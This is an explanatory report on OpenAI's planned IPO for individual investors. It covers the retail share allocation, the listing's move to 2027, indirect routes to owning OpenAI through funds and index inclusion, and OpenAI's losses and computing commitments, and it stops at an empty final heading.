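# Should individual investors buy into OpenAI's IPO? The debate over an unprofitable company

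## What OpenAI promised individual investors and where the listing stands

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, intends to sell shares to the public for the first time, probably in 2027. In April 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would reserve some of those shares for individual investors. Commentators have argued since then over whether individuals should buy them. OpenAI loses money, and the investors who bought into it in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion.

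### How an IPO works

A private company's shares belong to founders, staff and invited investors, and do not trade on a stock exchange. An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone with a brokerage account can buy and sell them. In the United States, the company must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, usually on Form S-1. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts, its risks and the terms of the sale. SEC staff check the document for missing or contradictory disclosure, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on IPOs explains.

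The company wants a high price to raise more money. The underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, have reasons to want the price both high and low. Their fee is typically a percentage of the price, but they also have to sell every share, often to clients whose business they want to keep, and a lower price makes that easier. Before trading starts, they ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price. They record the answers in an "order book" and recommend an offer price, and the company makes the final decision.

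A buyer who gets an allocation pays that offer price. Everyone else has to wait until trading starts and pay the market price, which can open far above or below the offer price. Supply is also limited in the first months because founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell during a lock-up period, typically 180 days. This scarcity can push the price up until the lock-up ends, when a rush of selling can push it down.

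Individuals mostly end up in the second group of buyers. The company and its underwriters decide how to divide the shares, and the SEC says in its guidance that it does not regulate that decision. Some underwriters have no individual clients. Most prefer institutions and wealthy people, who they think can buy large blocks, bear a loss and hold for longer. When demand far exceeds the number of shares, as in a "hot" IPO, the banks usually favour their most valued clients, and the online brokers that serve small investors often have only a few shares to pass on. Individuals typically receive 5% to 10% of an offering, according to Babu's Reuters report on Friar's remarks, *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors*.

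### The March 2026 funding round

By the time Friar spoke, OpenAI had sold shares to some individuals. On 31 March 2026 it closed a private funding round with $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money (OpenAI, 2026). The $730 billion valuation that also appears in press accounts of the round excludes it.

Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had pledged $110 billion of the committed total, but only a portion arrived that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors*. Nvidia and SoftBank each owed another $10 billion in July and $10 billion in October. Another $35 billion from Amazon depended on conditions, among them an IPO before the end of 2028. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to list eventually, even if it was in no hurry.

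Individuals invested just over $3 billion, compared with an original target of $1 billion. Their money made up about 2.5% of the round and, at the round's valuation, bought roughly a third of one percent of the company. Banks such as JP Morgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs ran the private placements they bought through, which are sales to selected buyers without SEC registration. Friar said the sale was the largest private placement those banks had ever done.

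Demand at three times the target is evidence that individuals wanted the shares. But these buyers were clients of very large banks paying the March price, so their demand is a weak guide to what people with a few thousand dollars to invest would pay a year later. OpenAI also announced that day that several exchange-traded funds run by the investment firm ARK Invest would hold its shares, which would give more people a way to invest. Friar told Axios that the company was thinking about access to "the economic upside" of the technology as well as to the technology itself.

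### What Friar said, and the 30% figure

In an interview with the business channel CNBC on 8 April, Friar said OpenAI would "for sure" hold a slice of its IPO for individuals. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, has the fullest available account of her reasoning. She argued that AI has to earn trust, and that this requires that "everyone partakes", rather than a small group gaining while "everyone else gets left behind". She cited a precedent from her time as finance chief of the payments company Square, now Block, which offered IPO shares directly to the small businesses that used its service. She also pointed to how Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had courted individual shareholders at the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

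Friar's case was partly commercial. Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026) quotes her as saying that wide public interest "helps when you're a consumer brand". She added that a company of OpenAI's size could not keep selling new shares forever, and that a listing would make it easier to borrow through convertible debt and investment-grade loans.

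None of these accounts has Friar naming a percentage of shares for individual investors. Babu gives no figure for OpenAI and attributes the plan to allocate "as much as 30%" to Musk, for SpaceX. Awesome Capital and Business Today also link the number to SpaceX. However, Gregory (2026), in *OpenAI Will Reserve Some of Its IPO Shares for Regular Investors*, told readers of a financial newsletter that Friar had confirmed "roughly 30%" for OpenAI, although the article's quotations from her contain no number. The 30% was probably SpaceX's figure, which many reports mentioned within a sentence or two of Friar's words.

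The difference amounts to billions of dollars. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might raise $60 billion or more, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly planning 2026-2027 IPO at valuation of up to $1T* (2025). In a $60 billion sale, the customary 5% to 10% for individuals would be $3 billion to $6 billion, and 30% would be $18 billion. A "slice" of unspecified size could therefore be no more than the customary share, and at the low end no more than individuals had already invested that March. The interview also doesn't bind OpenAI to anything. The company and its banks will decide the division when they prepare the sale, and OpenAI's short public statement on its IPO filing, two months after the interview, did not mention individual investors.

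### How the date moved to 2027

According to the October 2025 report, OpenAI could file for an IPO as early as the second half of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Friar seems to have doubted that timetable before she made her promise. Two days before the CNBC interview, Malik (2026) cited in *OpenAI IPO* a report by the technology publication The Information that Friar did not think the company would be ready in 2026, while chief executive Sam Altman was aiming for the fourth quarter.

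On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1, which lets the regulator begin its review before the accounts become public. Its statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), left the timing open, saying "it may be a while" because some of its plans, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on a listing that could come as soon as the autumn. Altman reportedly told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026).

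Price then became an obstacle to the listing. On 25 June The New York Times reported that advisers had given Altman two options: list sooner at a lower valuation, or wait until 2027 and go public at $1 trillion. According to Quartz's (2026) account of the story, he refused to consider less than $1 trillion. The advisers had been watching SpaceX, which listed that month and whose shares had lost about a quarter of their peak value within a week. Swings in technology stocks had also raised doubts about whether individuals would buy OpenAI at the price it wanted. Friar's promise looks different in this context, since a trillion-dollar price would depend partly on demand from small investors. The prospect of a delay also hurt existing backers. SoftBank's shares fell more than 12% the next day, and the company had until March 2027 to repay a $40 billion loan it had taken out to fund its OpenAI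 commitments.

*OpenAI IPO May Not Be Coming Anytime Soon, Veteran Journalist Says* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the CNBC journalist David Faber questioned whether this was a delay, saying there had never been much evidence for a 2026 timetable. The research firm PitchBook (2026) noted in July that OpenAI had not committed to a date, and *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the company had not yet held pre-IPO meetings with investors. Faber is right about the public record, but according to the Times, preparations inside the company had pointed to the autumn.

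Friar gave staff a firmer date at a meeting on 19 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She told them OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth held up. Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) reports that Friar called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the money raised in March let the company choose when to list.

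On 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief asked Altman whether OpenAI would list in 2026 or 2027. He answered "not 2026", the first on-the-record confirmation that the company would not list that year. With "everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, places the remark in the context of the preceding days, when a researcher resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and calls to slow development followed.

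Safety may well have decided the delay in September, but it cannot explain the whole postponement. Friar's reported doubts about readiness date from April and the standoff over price from June, and employees had heard "2027" three weeks before Altman spoke to Fortune. The reason for the delay matters to would-be buyers because it affects how long they may have to wait. If OpenAI is waiting for a better price, it can list as soon as the market will pay it, but if it is waiting for industry and governments to agree on safety, as Altman suggested, nobody can say what would end the wait.

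OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), dated 1 December, narrows that to the first half of the year and reports that the company is still seeking private money, on reduced terms. In early December, when SpaceX and Anthropic were already on the stock market, OpenAI had not set an offer price or the portion of shares reserved for individual investors.

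### The two questions in dispute

The debate involves two questions. The first is whether it is wise for an individual to put savings into OpenAI, given its losses, its price and the way IPO shares tend to perform. The second is whether it is fair, or good for the public, for OpenAI to sell to individuals. Friar's argument about trust and shared gains is relevant only to the second question. Someone could accept all of it and still do better to keep their money elsewhere. The shares could also make money for the people who get an allocation, while most of the public that Friar had in mind never gets one.

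## The ways an individual can own part of OpenAI

People can gain or lose money on OpenAI without getting an IPO allocation. A person's "exposure" to a company is the amount of their money that rises and falls with its value, whether they own its shares directly or hold something that contains them. There are six main ways to get exposure to OpenAI.

| Route | Who can use it | Price | Fees | Ease of selling | Information |
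|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private placement through a bank | Wealthy clients whom the bank invites | The funding round's price | A one-off fee, or a yearly fee plus a share of profits | Hard before OpenAI lists | Whatever the bank passes on |
| Fund that holds OpenAI shares | Anyone with a brokerage account | The fund's market price | A yearly fee | Any trading day | The fund's reports, without OpenAI's accounts |
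| IPO allocation | Customers of a broker that gets shares | The offer price | Usually no separate charge | Usually from the first day of trading | The prospectus |
| Purchase once trading starts | Anyone with a brokerage account | The market price | The broker's commission, if any | Any trading day | The prospectus, then regular public reports |
| Index fund or retirement plan | Anyone who saves in one | The market price when the fund buys | The fund's yearly fee | Any trading day, though retirement accounts limit withdrawals | OpenAI's public reports, once it lists |
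| Shares of a company with an OpenAI stake | Anyone with a brokerage account | That company's market price | The broker's commission, if any | Any trading day | That company's reports, with limited detail on OpenAI |

An individual could own OpenAI shares directly by getting an allocation in the IPO or buying them on the exchange, but neither was possible yet in December 2026. The other routes offer indirect ownership through a fund, a bank's investment vehicle or another company.

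### The bank placement and who counts as an individual

US rules limit many private investments to "accredited investors". According to Stash's *What an OpenAI IPO Could Mean for Everyday Investors* (2026), a person qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple) in each of the past two years and a reasonable expectation of the same this year. Holders of certain financial licences also qualify.

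Many professionals near retirement would pass that test, but the banks' usual clients are far richer, judging by a similar deal. When Anthropic raised money privately in February 2026, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley offered the investment to their wealth clients. Goldman's average wealth account held about $70 million, and Morgan Stanley typically worked with clients who had $20 million or more, according to Private Banker International, which relays terms the Financial Times obtained.

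The charges also differed a lot. Morgan Stanley asked for a single fee of 1%, while Goldman asked for 1.25% in management fees and 17.5% of the profits if returns reached at least 8%. On a $1 million investment that doubled in two years, a client would have paid Morgan Stanley $10,000, or paid Goldman up to $175,000 of the profit plus about $25,000 in management fees, assuming the 1.25% was charged yearly. Goldman invested its own money alongside its clients and said it usually acts as a fiduciary in such deals, which means it must put their interests first. Morgan Stanley offered the investment without recommending it. Two of the same banks sold OpenAI's March placement, though its terms may have been different.

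Friar noted that only wealthy individuals could take part at that point, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. Someone with $20 million can put $200,000 into a company that might fail and risk only 1% of their wealth. For someone with $50,000 saved, 1% is $500, an amount no private bank would handle. A wealthy client can also wait years to sell, as holders may have to, because private shares are hard to value and sell, as Stash warns.

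By the autumn, OpenAI had not opened private investment to a wider group of individuals. It was trying to raise another $20 billion and had secured $11 billion of it, and an additional offer to wealthy individuals might count towards the goal (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026)).

A less official way to invest in OpenAI is to buy a share of a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company or fund set up to hold a single asset. According to Morningstar's *Before its IPO, OpenAI is already selling to the public*, some individuals probably got a piece of OpenAI this way, despite a warning from the company in 2025. That year the brokerage Robinhood announced digital tokens tied to OpenAI shares. OpenAI replied that it had approved no transfer of equity, and Robinhood later explained that a special-purpose vehicle held the shares and that the tokens were not technically equity. Anyone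 who invests through such a vehicle depends on its paperwork as well as on OpenAI's success.

### How much OpenAI an ARK fund contains

Anyone who can buy shares on a stock exchange can own part of OpenAI indirectly through three of ARK Invest's exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which pool investors' money and invest it in many companies. ARK put $240 million into OpenAI's March funding round through these funds, according to Malik (2026) in *Cathie Wood Makes $240M Bet In OpenAI's Mammoth Fundraise As IPO Looms*. On 1 April, OpenAI made up 3.1% of the ARK Innovation ETF and 3.0% of each of the other two, which focus on financial technology and the internet.

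At that weight, a $1,000 investment in the Innovation fund included $31 of OpenAI and $969 of ARK's other picks. If OpenAI had doubled in value and nothing else had moved, the investment would have grown to $1,031. Someone who wanted $1,000 of OpenAI through this fund would have needed to invest about $32,000, and their return would still have depended almost entirely on the other companies. The fund had just finished its worst quarter since early 2025.

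OpenAI's weight in the fund also changes when the other holdings rise or fall, when ARK revises its estimate of OpenAI's value, and when investors add or withdraw money. If investors withdrew a fifth of the Innovation fund's money and ARK sold only listed shares to pay them, OpenAI's weight would rise from 3.1% to nearly 3.9%, and the remaining investors would have a larger share of their money in a holding the fund cannot easily sell.

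Morningstar points out that the arrangement lets OpenAI reach individual investors without taking on a public company's obligations. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, called the approach "deliberately selective". She argued that sending individuals through banks and ARK lets OpenAI accept money from many more people without adding each of them to its own list of shareholders. ETF buyers can look up the fund's holdings but can't see OpenAI's accounts. ARK knows more than they do, and in practice they rely on its judgement of the price.

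### Listed funds whose price can part from their holdings

Robinhood Ventures Fund I holds a more concentrated set of private companies than ARK's fund, which has about $31 of every $1,000 in OpenAI. Robinhood's fund includes the payments firm Stripe and the data company Databricks, and it bought $75 million of OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *You can buy OpenAI shares on Robinhood now* (2026). It has no minimum investment, accreditation requirement or performance fee. Its expense ratio is 3.13%, so investors pay about $31 a year in running costs for every $1,000 invested.

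Robinhood's fund is a closed-end fund, so its price can stay above the value of its holdings (a premium) or below it (a discount) for as long as buyers and sellers are willing to trade there. An ETF's price usually stays closer to the value of its holdings because large trading firms can exchange a basket of those holdings for new ETF shares, or do the reverse. If the ETF's price rises well above that value, the firms can get new shares this way and sell them at a profit, which pushes the price back down. A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of shares, which investors can then only trade with one another.

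News of the OpenAI purchase sent the fund's price up 12% before the market opened. But the fund had only exchanged $75 million in cash for OpenAI shares. Unless it bought them at a discount, its holdings were worth no more than before. Axios was still trying to confirm the price it had paid. Most of the jump was probably a premium investors paid for access to OpenAI.

Buyers who pay a premium over the value of a fund's assets can lose money even if none of the companies in the fund becomes less valuable. If a fund holds $25 of assets per share and trades at $28, someone who buys at $28 loses about 11% if the premium disappears. Shortly after the March round, Morningstar described Robinhood's fund as trading only slightly above its $25 list price after a bumpy debut, so a buyer at that point would have faced less of this risk than one who bought on the April news.

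Malik lists other funds, including Destiny Tech100 and the Fundrise Innovation Fund, that small traders have bought to invest in private technology companies. Their appeal came from companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so a buyer who mainly wants OpenAI should first check how much of each fund is invested in it.

### Buying in the IPO or afterwards

An IPO allocation would give individuals a direct holding in OpenAI and a prospectus to read before buying, both of which the earlier routes lack. OpenAI has not yet made an S-1 public, so people who bought into ARK's or Robinhood's fund in the spring and summer of 2026 had no audited account of the company's revenue, costs or dependence on a few partners. Investors who wait for the S-1 give up any gain between now and the listing, but they can see what the business costs to run before buying.

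Friar's promise doesn't make clear who would get an allocation, because "individual investor" also covers the very rich. SpaceX courted small shareholders, but JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America gave their top wealth clients privileged access to its IPO shares and exclusive presentations by Musk, according to a New York Times report summarised in EMARKETER's *SpaceX access*. The banks used the allocation to try to win and keep rich customers. OpenAI could likewise keep its word by setting aside a generous share for individuals, even if little of it reached people with a few thousand dollars.

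Investors who don't get an allocation of shares at the IPO price can pay much more. Anthropic's first trade in November was at $111.50 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), while investors with an allocation had paid $83.

### Shares of companies that own part of OpenAI

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank all have money in OpenAI, and anyone can buy their shares. An investor's exposure to OpenAI depends on the size of the stake relative to the value of the company that owns it. A $30 billion stake is 1% of a company worth $3 trillion, so $1,000 of that company's shares would contain about $10 of OpenAI. If a company worth $150 billion held the same stake, $1,000 of its shares would contain about $200 of OpenAI.

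Shares in the American technology giants that own part of OpenAI will mostly follow those companies' own sales and profits. SoftBank is much smaller and has borrowed to pay for its stake, so its shares are more sensitive to news about OpenAI. Some of these investors also do business with OpenAI. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that OpenAI runs on, so trouble at OpenAI could reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of its stake.

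All four companies publish accounts and their shares are easy to sell, so buying those shares is the most transparent route before the IPO. The exposure to OpenAI is very diluted, except through SoftBank, where the buyer is also exposed to SoftBank's debt.

### Exposure without choosing it

Some savers probably already own a little of OpenAI without knowing it. OpenAI said its March investors included Fidelity, accounts advised by T. Rowe Price, funds affiliated with BlackRock, and the University of California's investment office. These institutions manage retirement money for millions of people. OpenAI did not say which funds or accounts hold the shares.

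A listing would spread ownership of OpenAI much further through index funds. An index is a list of shares chosen by published rules, and an index fund buys the shares on that list, roughly in proportion to each company's size. The fund's manager doesn't judge whether a company is worth its price. When a company joins an index, every fund that tracks the index has to buy its shares. Many Americans save for retirement in such funds through employer-run 401(k) plans, and many pension plans and mutual funds use the S&P and Nasdaq indexes as benchmarks (Veiga, 2026, *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*).

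How soon these savers would own OpenAI depends on which index their fund follows. Nasdaq changed its rules in March 2026, before SpaceX's IPO, and a large new company can now join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. The index covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange and doesn't require them to be profitable. Anthropic began trading on 19 November and will join on 21 December (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). OpenAI could join just as quickly if it lists on Nasdaq.

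The S&P 500 is much harder to enter. Its operator, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), considered making exceptions for very large companies and rejected all of them on 4 June. A new company must therefore still meet three conditions that matter for OpenAI:

- It must have traded for at least 12 months since its IPO.
- It must have made a net profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined.
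- At least 10% of its shares must be available for the public to trade, a proportion known as the free float.

If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, the waiting period alone would keep it out until 2028, and the profit rule would exclude it as long as it loses money. It might also fail the float rule at first, because a $60 billion sale at a $1 trillion valuation, the figures in early press reports, would put only 6% of the company on the market until the lock-up ended.

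On the same day, however, S&P Dow Jones Indices opened a faster way into its total-market indexes, which aim to include nearly every listed US company. A very large company with a small float can now qualify if its tradable shares are worth at least 10% of the value of the 100th largest company in the index. OpenAI's hypothetical $60 billion float would meet that threshold because the 100th largest company is worth far less than $600 billion. A company that also meets the other fast-track criteria joins with five business days' notice, so a total-market fund could buy OpenAI in its second week of trading. The index providers Russell and Morningstar have also eased their rules, according to a Fortune report cited in Shopifreaks' *S&P Dow Jones Indices refuses to fast-track SpaceX and Anthropic* (2026).

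More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100. Market estimates put their coming purchases of Anthropic at about $6 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). On those figures, $1,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would include about $7.50 of Anthropic stock. Even if that stock became worthless, the saver would lose less than on an ordinary bad day in the stock market. But $6 billion of buying regardless of price can push a share price up, especially when insiders can't yet sell, and existing shareholders gain most from that.

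Nasdaq defends early entry by arguing that an index of the largest companies misrepresents the market if it leaves out one of them for months. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) objected to the exceptions that S&P was considering. US law exempts publishers from the rules for investment advisers, and index providers have relied on that exemption. The group argued that if S&P adopted the changes, regulators should reconsider whether the exemption still applied, since index providers could then seem to be promoting particular shares. S&P refused to make the changes, so the delay remains for S&P 500 funds, but not for total-market or Nasdaq-100 funds.

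An S&P 500 fund is therefore a better choice for someone who wants to avoid OpenAI, at least until the company turns a profit. Even then, the investor would have an indirect stake in OpenAI through Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which are among the largest companies in the index.

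## OpenAI's losses and spending commitments

OpenAI is far from the profit it would need to join the S&P 500, but it is hard to tell from the news how much it loses. Published figures for 2025 alone include $8 billion, $21 billion and $38.5 billion. All three are probably right, because they measure different things.

### Four measures of a loss

Suppose a company takes in $100 in a year and has running costs of $170, including $20 of its own shares given to staff as pay. Its operating loss is $70. Its adjusted operating loss is $50, which leaves out the shares because no cash changes hands.

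The net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. If the cost of an old promise to investors rises by $60 on paper, the net loss is $130. The cash burn may be only $35 if the company has $15 of unpaid bills at the end of the year. Cash burn can also exceed the operating loss, because a company pays for equipment upfront but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

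Investors can use cash burn to estimate how soon a company will need more money, and the operating loss to judge whether its revenue covers its costs. The adjusted figure, which excludes stock pay, makes the business look slightly better than it is, because shareholders bear that cost through dilution.

### The 2025 accounts

In June 2026, the technology blogger Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He said the Financial Times had verified them. Revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue. About half of all costs, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes most of that paid for training models.

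A $41.55 billion non-cash charge made the net loss much larger. Until OpenAI converted to a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its investors held interests that could convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record the rising value of those interests as a liability. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) relays this explanation from the Financial Times, which gave a lower estimate of the charge, roughly $30 billion. The total net loss was $60.35 billion, of which $38.53 billion remained after OpenAI assigned part to other owners' interests. This headline number is a poor measure of the business because most of it came from OpenAI's rising valuation.

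OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 was far smaller than its operating loss. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts it at about $8 billion. *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (The Manila Times, 2026), a Reuters story, gives the same figure as the amount OpenAI "spent" that year. That can't mean total spending, which was four times as much. Stock pay and unpaid bills probably account for some of the gap between the operating loss and the cash burn. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

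Allie Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was reluctant to judge the company on leaked figures when an S-1 might soon replace them. The S-1 is still confidential, but the leaked revenue matches the $13 billion that Reuters' source gave four months earlier.

### The first nine months of 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and an adjusted operating loss equal to 122% of that revenue, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers*. The loss was therefore about $7 billion, and OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue.

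OpenAI's margin worsened to minus 150% in the second quarter, then improved to minus 109% in the third, when revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion. The loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

The Financial Times reported OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss as about $13.5 billion, which is the same loss with stock pay included. Stock pay was $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's story. Anthropic had higher revenue that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million.

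| Period | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1bn | – | $20.9bn | $8bn |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.7bn | about $7bn | – | $3.7bn |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7bn | $10.1bn | – | – |
| Third quarter 2026 | $10bn | $10.9bn | about $13.5bn | – |
| 2026 forecast | $35bn | – | – | $45bn |
| 2027 forecast | about $105bn | – | – | $40bn |

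*A dash means that the sources used here give no figure.*

OpenAI has published none of the numbers in this table. They come from leaked accounts, documents it gave to investors, or unnamed people who know its finances. The company's public statements are mostly about growth. OpenAI said in March that it was earning $2 billion a month, and in December it told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had grown more than 70% in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

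Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than actual revenue over a year. Friar put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, when actual revenue was $13 billion. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September, but it expects actual revenue of $35 billion for 2026.

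### What OpenAI expects to earn and burn

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has given the revenue forecasts to investors.

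As recently as February, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implies an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. 杨 attributes the cash burn mainly to computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device. OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of cash, since it had more than $100 billion at the end of September.

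OpenAI's forecast requires annual revenue to triple in 2027. Revenue would have to average about $26 billion a quarter, up from the nearly $13 billion OpenAI expects in the last quarter of 2026. Even then, cash burn would fall by only $5 billion while revenue rose by $70 billion. If revenue roughly equals cash received, OpenAI's cash spending would rise from about $80 billion to $145 billion, using more than 90% of the new revenue.

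OpenAI's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. The company beat its 2025 revenue projection of $10 billion and burned slightly less cash than planned. But ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, according to *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026). Revenue for 2026 now looks set to exceed the earlier forecast by about 16%, and cash burn by 80%.

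OpenAI's largest cash losses may come after 2027. A July presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, and revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If that total still holds and $85 billion of it falls in 2026 and 2027, the remaining $193 billion or so would average about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. This is consistent with an older plan described by Fortune (2025), which had an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and substantial profits by 2030. An investor who buys at an IPO in early 2027 would have to hold the shares through those losses to benefit from the projected profits.

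### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

Most of the money goes on chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. In *OpenAI*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes (2026) puts the company's commitments to seven suppliers at more than $1.15 trillion. The total comes from an earlier count by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who explains how he arrived at each number. The amounts below come from Rolfes's chart.

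| Supplier | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350bn | An estimate for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, whose price is undisclosed |
| Oracle | $300bn | Cloud computing at $60bn a year for five years |
| Microsoft | $250bn | A commitment to buy cloud services |
| Amazon | $138bn | A $38bn seven-year contract, plus a later $100bn expansion |
| Nvidia | $100bn | The most Nvidia said it might invest in OpenAI, alongside a chip order |
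| AMD | $90bn | The revenue AMD could earn from 6 gigawatts of chips |
| CoreWeave | $22bn | Data centre contracts through 2029 |

These add up to $1.25 trillion rather than $1.15 trillion because the lower total predates the Amazon expansion. Only about $710 billion of this, for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, comes from contracts with a stated value. For Broadcom, Tunguz multiplied the planned capacity by an industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt (a unit of electrical power used to measure the size of data centres). The Nvidia figure is even weaker because it is an amount that Nvidia might have paid to OpenAI, and by February 2026 Nvidia was finalising a $30 billion investment.

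OpenAI has given several totals for its spending. It once said it had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure "in the coming years", then told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Business Today reported in April that Friar was uneasy even about the smaller plan.

The $600 billion and $1.15 trillion figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. Tunguz counted contracts that run as late as 2035. When he spread the payments over time, about $650 billion fell before 2031, close to the $600 billion OpenAI plans to spend, and the remaining $500 billion came later. He warned that his yearly estimates could be wrong by 30% to 50%, so the close match is partly luck.

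The plan has grown since February. Rochefort (2026), in *OpenAI flambe*, reported in July that the infrastructure budget to 2030 had risen to $750 billion, and a presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the February figure was for computing while the $856 billion also covered infrastructure, so the real increase may be smaller than 43%.

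OpenAI's projected cash burn to 2030 fell from $305 billion to $278 billion between May and July, even though its computing budget rose. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. A company such as Oracle borrows money to build a data centre, and OpenAI pays to use it over many years. This reduces OpenAI's early cash burn but leaves it with later payments that an investor looking only at cash burn would miss.

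### The cap on payments to Microsoft

In addition to its computing bills, OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, received 20% of the sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC. In April 2026 the companies kept the percentage but capped the total. Payments will continue through 2030 and no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. The same deal ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive, and let OpenAI sell all its products through other cloud companies.

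Neither company announced the size of the cap. The Information reported that it is $38 billion, but Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report.

If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of all its revenue and payments count toward the $38 billion cap from 2026, it would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. Based on OpenAI's own forecasts, it would pay about $28 billion in 2026 and 2027 and the remaining $10 billion during 2028. After that, it would keep the 20% that had gone to Microsoft.

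Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, while PitchBook's research estimates $70 billion to $97 billion. To save $97 billion, OpenAI would need total revenue of about $675 billion over the period, because Microsoft's 20% share would otherwise be $135 billion, or $97 billion more than the cap. With total revenue of $300 billion, OpenAI would save $22 billion, and below $190 billion it would save nothing. PitchBook considers positive free cash flow impossible without the cap, but the cap does not protect shareholders if growth disappoints.

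### The argument that the losses are an investment

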